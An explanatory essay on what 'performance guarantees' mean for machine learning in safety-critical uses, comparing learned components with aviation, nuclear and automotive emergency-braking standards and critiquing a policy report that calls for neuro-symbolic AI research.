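# Performance guarantees as an engineering standard for machine learning: what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering teach

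## What does it mean to guarantee how a system will perform?

A performance guarantee is a claim that a system will behave within set limits, stated together with its conditions and the support for it. Engineers most want such guarantees for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Airliners, reactors, ventilators and railway signals are examples. Some of these systems have become very dependable. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk for jet airliners in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

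In machine learning, developers fit a model to examples instead of writing out its rules, and such models now help to steer cars and read medical scans. Some researchers and policy writers argue that this software should carry the kind of guarantee that an airliner carries. But engineers use the word "guarantee" for several different things, and confusing them quickly leads to mistakes in the argument.

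The automatic emergency brake in an ordinary car illustrates all of them. Its sensors, often a camera and a radar, scan the road ahead. When the software computes that a crash is imminent, it warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, made these brakes compulsory on new light vehicles from 2029. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* requires a car on a test track to stop without touching a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the car must avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and must at least begin braking at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians.

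### Risk, and how much of it people will tolerate

The National Academies define harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian its camera has not detected is in a hazardous condition, even though the driver may still look up in time. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software products, gives the usual formula, likelihood multiplied by severity, and adds that rough grades such as "unlikely" and "severe" are mostly good enough for deciding which hazards to tackle first. This scale can include both a reactor meltdown, because it is so severe, and everyday car crashes, because they are so frequent.

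Every system carries some risk, so safety cannot be absolute. A National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk falls below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context, and rejects the idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe. Tolerable risk varies with how a system is used and changes over time. A military aircraft may be allowed to carry more risk than the same aircraft in airline service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any passenger would now. Engineers can estimate a system's risk, but they cannot calculate how much risk the public ought to bear.

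The dispute over the braking rule was about exactly this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, proposed that in tests above 30 km/h a car be allowed to touch the mannequin if it had slowed to 25 km/h or less, which would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10 per cent. NHTSA answered that hitting a person is "not acceptable at any speed under any conditions". But the agency's false-alarm tests allow a car to brake unnecessarily by up to 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity). Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, had asked for zero. NHTSA replied that smaller decelerations are hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash. It also said that it did not require the brake to work in all weather. The legal requirement to avoid hitting a pedestrian therefore applies only to a defined set of track conditions.

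### Per hour, per demand, per prediction

An automatic emergency brake can fail by not braking when a crash is coming, or by braking when there is no danger. Engineers measure the first kind of failure as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when it needs to act. Unneeded braking can happen at any time while driving, so it is better measured as a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Machine learning adds a third measure, the error per prediction, and a model that processes 30 camera frames a second makes 108,000 predictions an hour.

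A number in one of these units means little in another. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver meets a real emergency once in 10,000 hours and the brake misses one emergency in a hundred, which works out to one miss per million hours. Suppose too that the brake slams on for no reason once in 100,000 hours. Both hourly rates look excellent, but there are ten needless stops for every missed emergency.

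The National Academies run into this difficulty too. They compare an error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for critical subsystems. The 5 per cent is per image. The report gives no unit for the failure rates, but engineers normally quote figures that small per hour. The gap is surely enormous, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many images the system processes in an hour and how many consecutive errors it takes to cause a dangerous failure.

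### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Reliability is whether a part performs as specified, while safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, and a designer can improve one while damaging the other. *Safety* gives an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A thinner, less reliable tank with a relief valve may protect people better.

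A system can also cause harm when no part of it is broken. Suppose a car approaches a steel plate that a road crew has laid over a trench. The radar correctly reports a large metal object in the lane, the software correctly follows its rule for such objects, and the brakes bring the car from 50 mph to a stop in front of a lorry. Earlier sensors had trouble with these plates, so NHTSA's tests include one, an inch thick and lying flat on the road. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with this class of problem, in which a system works as its designers intended but meets a situation it cannot handle.

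The separation between the reliability of parts and the safety of the whole is encouraging for machine learning, because a system with unreliable parts can still be safe if something else catches their mistakes. *Safety* advises developers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and to build protection around it.

### The specification, and what replaces it in a learned component

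A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification was right for the purpose. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit low-speed emergency brakes as standard, and by 2022 about 90 per cent of new light vehicles in the United States had an emergency brake. According to NHTSA, the promise covered speeds only up to about 25 mph, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above that. A manufacturer could therefore verify a brake that does little in the crashes that cause most deaths and injuries. Similarly, about 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so a specification with only daylight tests would leave out the conditions in which most of these deaths occur.

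Both checks require a specification, and a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, doesn't have one in the usual sense. A programmer who writes the rule that turns speed and distance into braking force works from a document, and a colleague can check the code against it. Nobody has such a document for "there is a pedestrian in this image", so developers collect labelled pictures instead. The National Academies point out that this set of examples is the component's specification. It is always incomplete, because no one can photograph every pedestrian in every light. Safety then depends on the assumption that the model will handle cases between the examples much as it handles the examples closest to them. Sometimes the model relies on an irrelevant feature instead. Developers discovered that one system for telling bears from dogs was using snow in the background.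 Engineers can't easily find such a fault by inspection, because training produces millions or billions of fitted numbers with nothing to explain what each one does.

### Six claims that go by one name

In November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline for its automatic emergency braking standard from 2029 to 2031. In the announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head said that emergency braking already "prevents countless crashes" but "has not progressed as much as expected". He was praising the technology's record in service while complaining that it fell short of a target, since model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Someone who calls a brake "guaranteed" might mean that it has a good service record, that it meets a target, or that it has a proof, a statistical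 bound, a margin or an approved process behind it.

A mathematical proof sounds like the strongest kind of guarantee. Suppose an engineer models a car as travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes bite and a steady deceleration a after that. The car needs vt + v²/2a metres to stop. At 80 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 35 metres, and a controller that always brakes at least that far from a stationary obstacle will provably never hit it. Formal verification extends this reasoning to whole designs by proving that a model of a system meets its specification for every input covered. But the proof applies only to the model. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs about 66 metres, so it crashes if it starts braking at 35. The theorem is still valid, because only a mistake in the derivation could refute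 it, but the crash shows that the model did not describe the car correctly. The proof also assumes that the sensors have detected the obstacle, and detection is most of the problem for a learned component.

Engineers derive a statistical bound from trials. If a brake fails with probability p on each demand, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A brake that fails one time in a hundred has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 trials in a row. An engineer who has seen 299 clean runs may claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the brake fails on fewer than one demand in a hundred. The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, because a brake worse than the bound would pass all 299 trials at most one time in twenty. The claim assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the emergencies drivers will meet. The second assumption is fragile for a learned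 component because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A failure rate clearly above one in a hundred would refute the bound, but a single failure on the road would not.

A strict test does not always give strong statistical evidence. An older NHTSA rating programme passed a car that succeeded in five runs out of seven. The 2024 rule is stricter, allowing no contact in any run the agency chooses to make. But if the agency makes only one run of a given test, a brake that works half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing it, compared with about 23 per cent under the five-in-seven rule. It helps that a car faces many different tests, but NHTSA itself had noted that repeated runs would give it more statistical power.

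Engineers can start from the result they want and divide that target among the components. Say a carmaker allows its automatic brake to miss one emergency in 1,000. It might allow 6 failures in 10,000 for detection, 2 for the control software and 2 for the brakes themselves. If every part keeps within its share, the whole system meets the target, because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. Backups are harder to account for, because their failures may be related. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000, but heavy snow may blind both at once. Aviation's well-known figure of one in a billion is a target, and so are the safety integrity levels in industrial standards, which set how dependable a safety function must be on a scale from 1 to 4.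 The National Academies suggest level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. A target is a demand, so it cannot be false, but the claim to have met it can be, if a part exceeds its share or the system fails in a way that nobody listed.

A safety margin is spare capacity, like that of a bridge built to hold several times its expected load. A carmaker whose brake is only required to avoid contact might design it to stop the car two metres short, and NHTSA leaves the size of such margins to manufacturers. The engineer claims that capacity exceeds the worst expected demand by a stated amount, which is true only if that demand was estimated correctly. If a road is slippery enough to use up the two metres, the estimate was wrong. Spare stopping distance also doesn't help if the camera never detects the pedestrian. Margins are hard to define for a learned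 component. AlexNet, an influential early image-recognition network, labelled a school bus an ostrich after a change to the image too small for people to see, so similarity to a familiar picture is not a reliable margin.

Process assurance is confidence in a product based on how people specified, built and checked it, without a measured failure rate. NHTSA considered accepting it in place of tests for unneeded braking. The agency asked whether carmakers might instead keep documents showing that they had followed standards such as ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics. Volkswagen was in favour, arguing that development is the best time to prevent false alarms. FCA, the maker of Chrysler cars, replied that a safety standard should apply only to the finished vehicle. NHTSA kept the tests, but conceded that they were "by no means comprehensive" and that good processes probably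 do make products safer. I think the concession matters more than the decision, because the two track tests give direct evidence about only two situations, while a sound process might help in many more, though that benefit has to be inferred. An audit can show that the documents are untrue, but to refute the inference, a critic would have to show that products built this way fail as often as others.

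A service record describes what has already happened. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimates that cars with emergency braking have 50 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and that the pedestrian version cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. As statements about the past, these estimates would be false only if someone had miscounted or had compared unlike groups, for instance if buyers of equipped cars were already more careful drivers. Anyone who uses them as a guarantee is also forecasting that next year's cars, software and roads will resemble those in the count, and later crashes can prove that forecast wrong. A record also needs a denominator, such as hours driven, to give a failure rate. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, mentions 18 complaints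 of unneeded braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped in the travel lane. Turning those complaints into a rate would require the hours those trucks drove and some idea of how many drivers never complained.

### The safety case

Engineers usually need several of these claims at once. In many industries they combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the emergency brake, they might divide the main claim into three: the car brakes in time when it needs to, it rarely brakes unnecessarily, and it warns the driver when the system isn't working. They could support the first claim with the stopping-distance proof for the controller and track trials of the detector. For the second, they would want field data and records of how they searched for causes of false alarms.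 A reviewer then checks whether the evidence for each claim is strong enough and whether the three claims together establish the main one.

*Safety* acknowledges that the format lets an outside auditor follow the reasoning and challenge it at specific points. Aurora, a developer of self-driving vehicles, has published the claims and subclaims of its own case, though not the supporting evidence. But the reasoning is mostly informal, and the developer and evaluator may end up negotiating how much evidence is enough. Readers can mistake the finished document for a proof, and evaluators may be inclined to confirm its argument instead of looking for the hazard it leaves out.

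## Why do some say machine learning should meet the standard of airliners and reactors?

Vincent Carchidi, a defence industry analyst, has made a detailed case for holding machine learning to the standard of older engineering. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, builds on the National Academies study, which treats aeroplanes, cars and nuclear technology as the models of safety-critical engineering. His reasoning comes down to five steps:

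1. Aeroplanes, cars and nuclear technology became great achievements partly because they came with guarantees on their performance.
2. Wherever failure can kill, people should ask the same of any new technology.
3. The most capable machine learning models offer no such guarantees.
4. Statistical learning alone cannot provide them, and current research is not moving in that direction.
5. The US government should therefore fund other methods, above all neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned models with hand-written rules and logic.

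Few people would object to asking for guarantees where lives are at stake, but the claim that older technologies offer them needs more care. Carchidi observes that a car engine runs on controlled explosions, yet most cars never blow up unexpectedly, and he concludes that cars offer performance guarantees. His evidence is a service record that covers only one hazard, explosion, and cars still crash every day. Airliners have a far better record, though they reached it through decades of accidents and corrections as well as calculation.

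Carchidi defines a performance guarantee as reliability high enough for a model to do its intended job in real conditions without regular human intervention or oversight. He divides it into accuracy, meaning the outputs are right for the application, and consistency, meaning the same input always produces the same output.

Read literally, this definition would disqualify an airliner, which has two pilots, and a reactor, which has a control room full of operators. Carchidi presumably means that nobody should have to check a component's every output, just as pilots don't have to recompute the flight computer's arithmetic. Consistency is also less useful than it looks, because a detector can consistently mistake a particular school bus for an ostrich, and a program that picks at random between two safe routes is inconsistent but harmless. No driver meets exactly the same scene twice, so a car's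 designer cares more about whether nearly identical scenes get nearly identical responses. The definition also leaves out a failure rate and an operational design domain (the conditions under which a system is designed to work), and an engineer would have to add both before testing a product against it.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academies committee thinks learned components fall short for several reasons. Training adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors on a set of examples, but rarely removes them all. Even a model that makes no errors on those examples may make some on new images. Mathematicians have proved limits on how large the error on new images can be, but the committee notes that the proofs depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

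Learning methods also tend to accept more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. Suppose that 95 per cent of a detector's test images show daylight and 5 per cent show night. Detector A misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent by night, an average of just under 2 per cent. Detector B misses 2 per cent by day and 4 per cent by night, an average of 2.1 per cent, so A scores better on the benchmark. But about 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, and with the error rates weighted to match, A misses about 16 per cent of pedestrians and B fewer than 4 per cent. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told the Academies' own writer that machine learning researchers have generally concentrated on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

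The car may also meet objects that were not in its training data. A designer can add a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar, but the detector is usually learned too and detects only the kinds of difference included in its own training. Engineers can test it on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they cannot check before deployment whether those objects resemble the ones the car will meet. The National Academies conclude that learned components do not yet meet safety-critical standards, because the statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events.

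The committee asks engineers to design systems that reach the required failure rate even though the learned components cannot. For example, a radar might detect objects that a camera misses, or a car might slow down whenever its detector reports high uncertainty. The committee's main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures that somebody has to reconcile. So when the Academies write that statistical learning "alone" cannot bridge the gap, they are mostly recommending better systems around the learned components, whereas Carchidi takes the same sentence as a reason to change the components themselves.

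He also applies it more widely than they did. The National Academies studied physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, as these stood at the end of 2024, and did not focus on chatbots. Carchidi's evidence is mostly about large language models. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and treatment recommendations than for robots and control systems. A car that hits a pedestrian has plainly failed, but it is much harder to list every answer a chatbot must not give, and without that list nobody can count its failures.

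### Ninety-five per cent of what?

Carchidi quotes the Academies' comparison between 95 per cent accuracy and 99.99999999 per cent to show how far machine learning has to go. The second figure allows one failure in ten billion, but the Academies had just named a target of one in a billion. Their summary instead compares 97.0 per cent with 99.9999999 per cent, which matches the target. The Academies took the 97.0 from a 2019 paper and did not specify whether the model had one guess per photograph or five, which makes a large difference to accuracy on ImageNet.

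An extra nine of reliability matters much less than the difference between errors per image and failures per hour. A camera that delivers 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector with a 5 per cent error rate makes 1,800 errors an hour. These errors don't cause 1,800 accidents, because most are gone by the next image and the car's software combines many images before it acts.

Suppose the car is in danger only when the detector misses an obstacle for a full second, which means 10 images in a row. If the detector misses one image in twenty and the misses are independent, the chance of 10 in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Such a run could start at any of the 36,000 images in an hour, so there would be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per hour, which is close to one failure in a billion hours.

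Successive images are not independent, because they show the same pedestrian in the same light. At the opposite extreme from independence, a detector that misses an obstacle once misses it in every image, and a car that meets 100 obstacles an hour has five dangerous misses an hour. A 5 per cent error rate is compatible with both this result and the one for independent errors, though they differ by a factor of more than a billion. The rate of dangerous misses therefore depends heavily on how errors cluster, which an accuracy score does not measure.

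The truth is probably much nearer the bad end. Even if only one obstacle in 10,000 is a kind the detector never recognises, this car will meet one every 100 hours. Raising the detector's average from 95 to 99 per cent may not help with that obstacle. The Academies are therefore right that higher benchmark scores will not produce an airliner's failure rate, but counting the nines in a reliability figure doesn't show how large the shortfall is. To estimate it, an engineer would have to find out which obstacles the detector consistently misses and how often another sensor catches them.

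### Evidence from planning

Carchidi's main evidence that models can become more capable without becoming dependable comes from tests of planning. One standard test is Blocksworld, in which a program must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving one block at a time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The model solved 97.8 per cent of the standard problems, but only 52.8 and 37.3 per cent on two altered versions. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested it on longer problems, and its score fell to 23.63 per cent on those that needed at least 20 steps.

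Fast Downward, a classical planner whose search procedure programmers wrote by hand, solved every problem in both studies. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the cost of running the o1 tests at nearly $1,900, while a classical planner runs on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. Carchidi infers that language models improve without gaining performance guarantees, and that their improvements do not carry over predictably to harder problems of the same kind.

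These results were well over a year old when he published them, and newer models have produced different results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, including logistics, lift control and puzzles. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the usual test set, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per task, and each classical planner had 30 minutes. The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string and ran the tasks again to test how much the models relied on familiar words.

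| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, though with one attempt at each task that lead could be luck. Gemini solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. But nobody can now cite Blocksworld to show that language models fail on long plans. The improvement extends to something close to Carchidi's consistency, since a scrambled task is logically the same task. After scrambling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer tasks and GPT-5 26 per cent fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer, and in the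 transport domain it solved four more.

Classical planners also fail on hard enough problems, despite Fast Downward's perfect score. The best one in the table left 126 tasks unsolved. Classical planners are not guaranteed to find a plan within half an hour, but any plan they return is guaranteed to work if the description of the problem is correct. When a classical planner fails, it returns nothing and the user knows it, whereas a language model may return a faulty plan that looks just like a good one.

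Corrêa and colleagues dealt with this by passing every plan through VAL, a program that checks whether each step is allowed and whether the last one reaches the goal. They discarded the plans that failed. Like a classical planner, a language model combined with VAL is guaranteed to release only plans that are valid for the problem as described. Carchidi is right that the model on its own has no such guarantee, but a hand-written check was enough to give the whole system one without making the model itself reliable.

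However, plans are unusually easy to check. VAL can test a plan for stacking blocks because the rules of Blocksworld are complete and exact. No comparable program can confirm that a patch of pixels is a pedestrian, or that a summary of a patient's notes includes everything important.

### Simple questions and small changes

Carchidi's other evidence all comes from older models. In a February 2025 study, Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions from tests that the field regarded as solved, making a perfect score possible, and called the corrected tests "platinum" benchmarks. On most of them, no model scored 100 per cent. Some of the errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models chose the first event in over 85 per cent of cases, sometimes after putting the events in the right order in their reasoning. When told to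 round up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes raised a number that was already whole.

Such errors would be easy to overlook in a hospital or a control room, because the reasoning before them reads well. They also show how averages can mislead, since a model can do well on a whole test while failing nearly every question of one type. Even a perfect score on a few hundred questions would support a claim of only about 99 per cent reliability, by the arithmetic of the 299 brake trials. That is far below the 99.999 per cent that Carchidi mentions as a traditional expectation.

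Carchidi also cites researchers who measured consistency. Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma or hash sign. GPT-4o's scores on a common test of general knowledge differed by 45.6 per cent between the best and worst choices. When Hochlehnert and colleagues moved small models between clusters of graphics processors, scores on a set of mathematics problems varied by up to 8 per cent. These results make it hard to trust a single published score from that period. They do not establish that current models are as sensitive, and the scrambled planning tasks give some reason to think that the best ones are less so.

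Failures in use are better evidence about safety than any of these tests. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. So many needed help at once that Waymo's remote operators seem to have been overwhelmed, and the company suspended its service for the day. Tests of a single car would not have uncovered this problem, because stopping is a sensible response for one confused car but may block an ambulance when many cars do it together.

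### From half the time to nearly always

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have their own measure of reliability, the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates one for each model. The 50 per cent horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR also estimates an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. It cautions that a horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can safely run unattended. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, so they are tidier than most real jobs.

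The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a way to extend such figures to higher reliability. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If its 50 per cent horizon is H, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/H). The longest task it completes with probability q is then H × log₂(1/q).

An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two working days. For this agent, the formula gives a horizon of about 5 hours at 80 per cent reliability, about 14 minutes at 99 per cent and 83 seconds at 99.9 per cent. At 99.999 per cent, the "five nines" standard, the horizon is 0.8 of a second.

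This is only an illustration. No one has given agents 100,000 one-second tasks and counted the failures, and it is not clear what a one-second software task would be. The formula also assumes that failures occur at random, but they might depend on the type of task. An agent that always succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks and always fails on the rest has the same 50 per cent horizon, but an employer who knew which tasks were which could rely on it completely for the half it can do. Checking the work and trying again also improves the odds of success, as it did with the planning tasks.

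The result also cannot be compared with an aircraft's failure rate, because METR's hours measure human effort and aviation's measure operation. A failed task may also be harmless, such as a program that does not run. Still, the calculation illustrates how a horizon measured at 50 per cent success can grow enormously while performance at 99.999 per cent remains poor or unknown.

### Did generative AI skip a stage?

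To explain why these models are so unreliable, Carchidi cites Mary Cummings, a defence analyst who has argued that militaries should keep generative AI out of all weapon control. She uses the US Department of Defense's Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, levels 4 to 6 cover testing in increasingly realistic surroundings, and levels 7 to 9 cover building the technology into working systems. According to Carchidi, Cummings calls the middle levels technological maturation and argues that generative AI skipped them. Drones went through 30 years of sustained military research and development, but generative AI had none before companies sold it to the public, so its developers lost the chance to learn from early failures in private.

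This account is broadly persuasive as history. Carchidi recalls that Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022 and soon withdrew it because it invented material. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. In an earlier essay, *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, Carchidi blamed the industry for this more than the technology, because companies had lowered their standard for what they would release.

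But the argument is about process, and knowing that developers skipped a stage is not enough to work out how often a product fails. The argument also supports a milder conclusion than Carchidi wants. If generative AI is unreliable because it skipped maturation, developers could do that work now, one application at a time, without necessarily adopting a different kind of AI. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, so developers have plenty of experience to learn from. But that experience is poor evidence of reliability in safety-critical use, because most of it comes from low-stakes tasks and nobody records how many of the answers were wrong.

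### The neuro-symbolic remedy

Carchidi's remedy draws on symbolic AI, an older tradition in which programmers write down knowledge as rules and logical statements, and the software reasons from them. Such a system can be accurate, consistent and open to audit within a narrow domain, but its performance collapses outside that domain. Learned models have the opposite strengths, and neuro-symbolic AI tries to combine the two. In a car, a neural network might identify objects on the road while written rules determine how the car may respond.

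Carchidi proposes that US federal agencies coordinate about $1.5 billion of research on safety-critical neuro-symbolic systems over five years, with $200 million in the first year. He would also add a research institute funded at $80 million to $100 million over the same five years, $60 million to $80 million more than such institutes usually receive at the start. One working group would set a research agenda for measuring these systems, and another would consider "Autonomy Readiness Levels", a military scale adapted for civilian systems that act on their own.

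Carchidi builds on a study by the National Academies, which expect his chosen remedy, neuro-symbolic models, to improve reasoning, explanation and decisions about safety. But the Academies also describe the existing models as improvised combinations of perception and reasoning, tailored by hand to particular domains. These models do well mainly in simulations and struggle to generalise to new tasks. This is a serious difficulty for Carchidi, because he considers ordinary machine learning unsafe precisely in unfamiliar situations.

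Written rules also cannot correct the learned part's errors. Suppose a robot must restack ten blocks, and its camera identifies each one correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it identifies all ten correctly only about 90 per cent of the time, so even a perfect planner will plan for the wrong arrangement about once in ten attempts. Rules can still provide some protection by forbidding certain actions whatever the camera detects, but a rule against hitting pedestrians only works if the car detects them.

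### Four objections

Carchidi answers four objections to his proposal. The first is that complex machine learning will always make errors, so engineers should isolate it and stop hoping for 99.999 per cent. He replies that this strengthens the case for neuro-symbolic research. A component with too many errors threatens the whole system, and if engineers isolate it until its outputs no longer matter, they lose most of its benefit.

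This leaves out components that are useful even though safety does not depend on them alone. Suppose a driver fails to brake in one emergency in 100, and an automatic brake misses one in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in one emergency in 1,000. The brake is only 90 per cent reliable, but it cuts the danger tenfold, provided that it rarely brakes without cause. George Pappas, who chaired the Academies committee, recommends much the same approach. According to Frueh, he called for safety filters and guardrails whenever engineers use machine learning in high-stakes settings. Carchidi's reply is much stronger for a driverless car, because there is no driver to catch the error.

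Critics might also say that the money belongs with mainstream machine learning, which is already on course to meet the standard. Carchidi answers that his programme would take little or nothing away from it, given how much private capital the field attracts. He adds that neural networks also once seemed unlikely to succeed, and that the government should hedge against a future in which companies keep testing unreliable systems on the public. This is a good argument for spending a modest sum on alternatives, but not for neuro-symbolic AI in particular, because the same reasoning would justify funding better uncertainty estimates or better methods of proof. It also does not settle whether mainstream research is on course. Carchidi saw no sign that it was, but the planning results show one kind of performance improving very quickly. A benchmark of 360 tasks is too small, though, to show the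 rate of rare failures falling to anything like an airliner's.

Some people also cite competition with China as a reason not to change course. Carchidi replies that real progress means trustworthy systems in the most sensitive parts of life, and that air travel would be unthinkable if one flight in five crashed. The comparison holds for uses that resemble flying, such as controlling a reactor, where a country gains little by being first to install a system that fails. But Carchidi acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that are wrong fairly often. They do so because a wrong answer is usually easy to discard. His argument therefore gives governments good reason to insist on reliability in hospitals and power stations, but much less reason to slow down elsewhere.

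The last objection is that AI differs so fundamentally from earlier technologies that their standards do not apply. Carchidi thinks it only looks that way because companies released the models before anyone understood them. More time would help, for example in developing a theory of how these models handle new inputs, but haste does not explain the whole difference. Pappas pointed out that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work in every environment. An aircraft's designers can list the conditions in which it will fly, but more years of study would not produce such a list for a general-purpose model, because its developers have chosen to build it for many tasks not fixed in advance.

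## What does aviation's one-in-a-billion target promise, and why are airliners so safe?

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target limits how often a single failure condition may occur. A failure condition is a defined effect on the aircraft, caused by one or more failures and graded by severity. Losing every cockpit display while flying in cloud is an example. Regulators call a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually by destroying the aircraft. A manufacturer has to show that each catastrophic condition will arise no more than about once in a billion flight hours. People often read the target as the chance that an airliner will crash, but an airliner has many such conditions and can also crash for reasons unconnected with its equipment.

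### Where the number comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, traces the one-in-a-billion figure to Concorde. According to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems, such as hydraulics and electrics, caused a tenth of these accidents, so they asked that such faults cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

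A manufacturer could only check that goal by adding up the risks from every system in the aircraft, which was hardly practical. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ per hour × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which used to coordinate Europe's regulators, wrote in *System Design and Analysis* that they had assumed the figure of 100 conditions "arbitrarily". If an aircraft has 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, its total risk is three times the goal.

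Sources also disagree about the accident rate at the start. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in 10 million hours, so Vincent describes the goal of one in 10 million as a deliberate improvement. The JAA says the goal only stops new aircraft from being worse than old ones. The two rates probably count different things, since Vincent refers to accidents in general and the regulators refer to serious ones. If the regulators had divided up Vincent's rate without asking for any improvement, the limit would have been four in a billion. This difference hardly matters, because the FAA accepts a calculated figure up to three times over the limit.

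When regulators adopted the target, meeting it meant that a catastrophe would almost never happen. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the reasoning from a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 300,000 hours a year in total. If all 100 conditions are at their limits, one of them will occur about once in 33 years. But fleets are now much larger, and Ladkin notes that Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 737s. With 5,000 aircraft each flying the same hours, the same risk would produce a catastrophe about every eight months.

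The FAA also defines an "extremely improbable" condition in words, as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. For a large fleet, this definition is stricter than the one-in-a-billion figure. Over 30 years, those 5,000 aircraft would fly 450 million hours, so a condition with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would have a 36 per cent chance of occurring at least once. The FAA therefore warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also stresses that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

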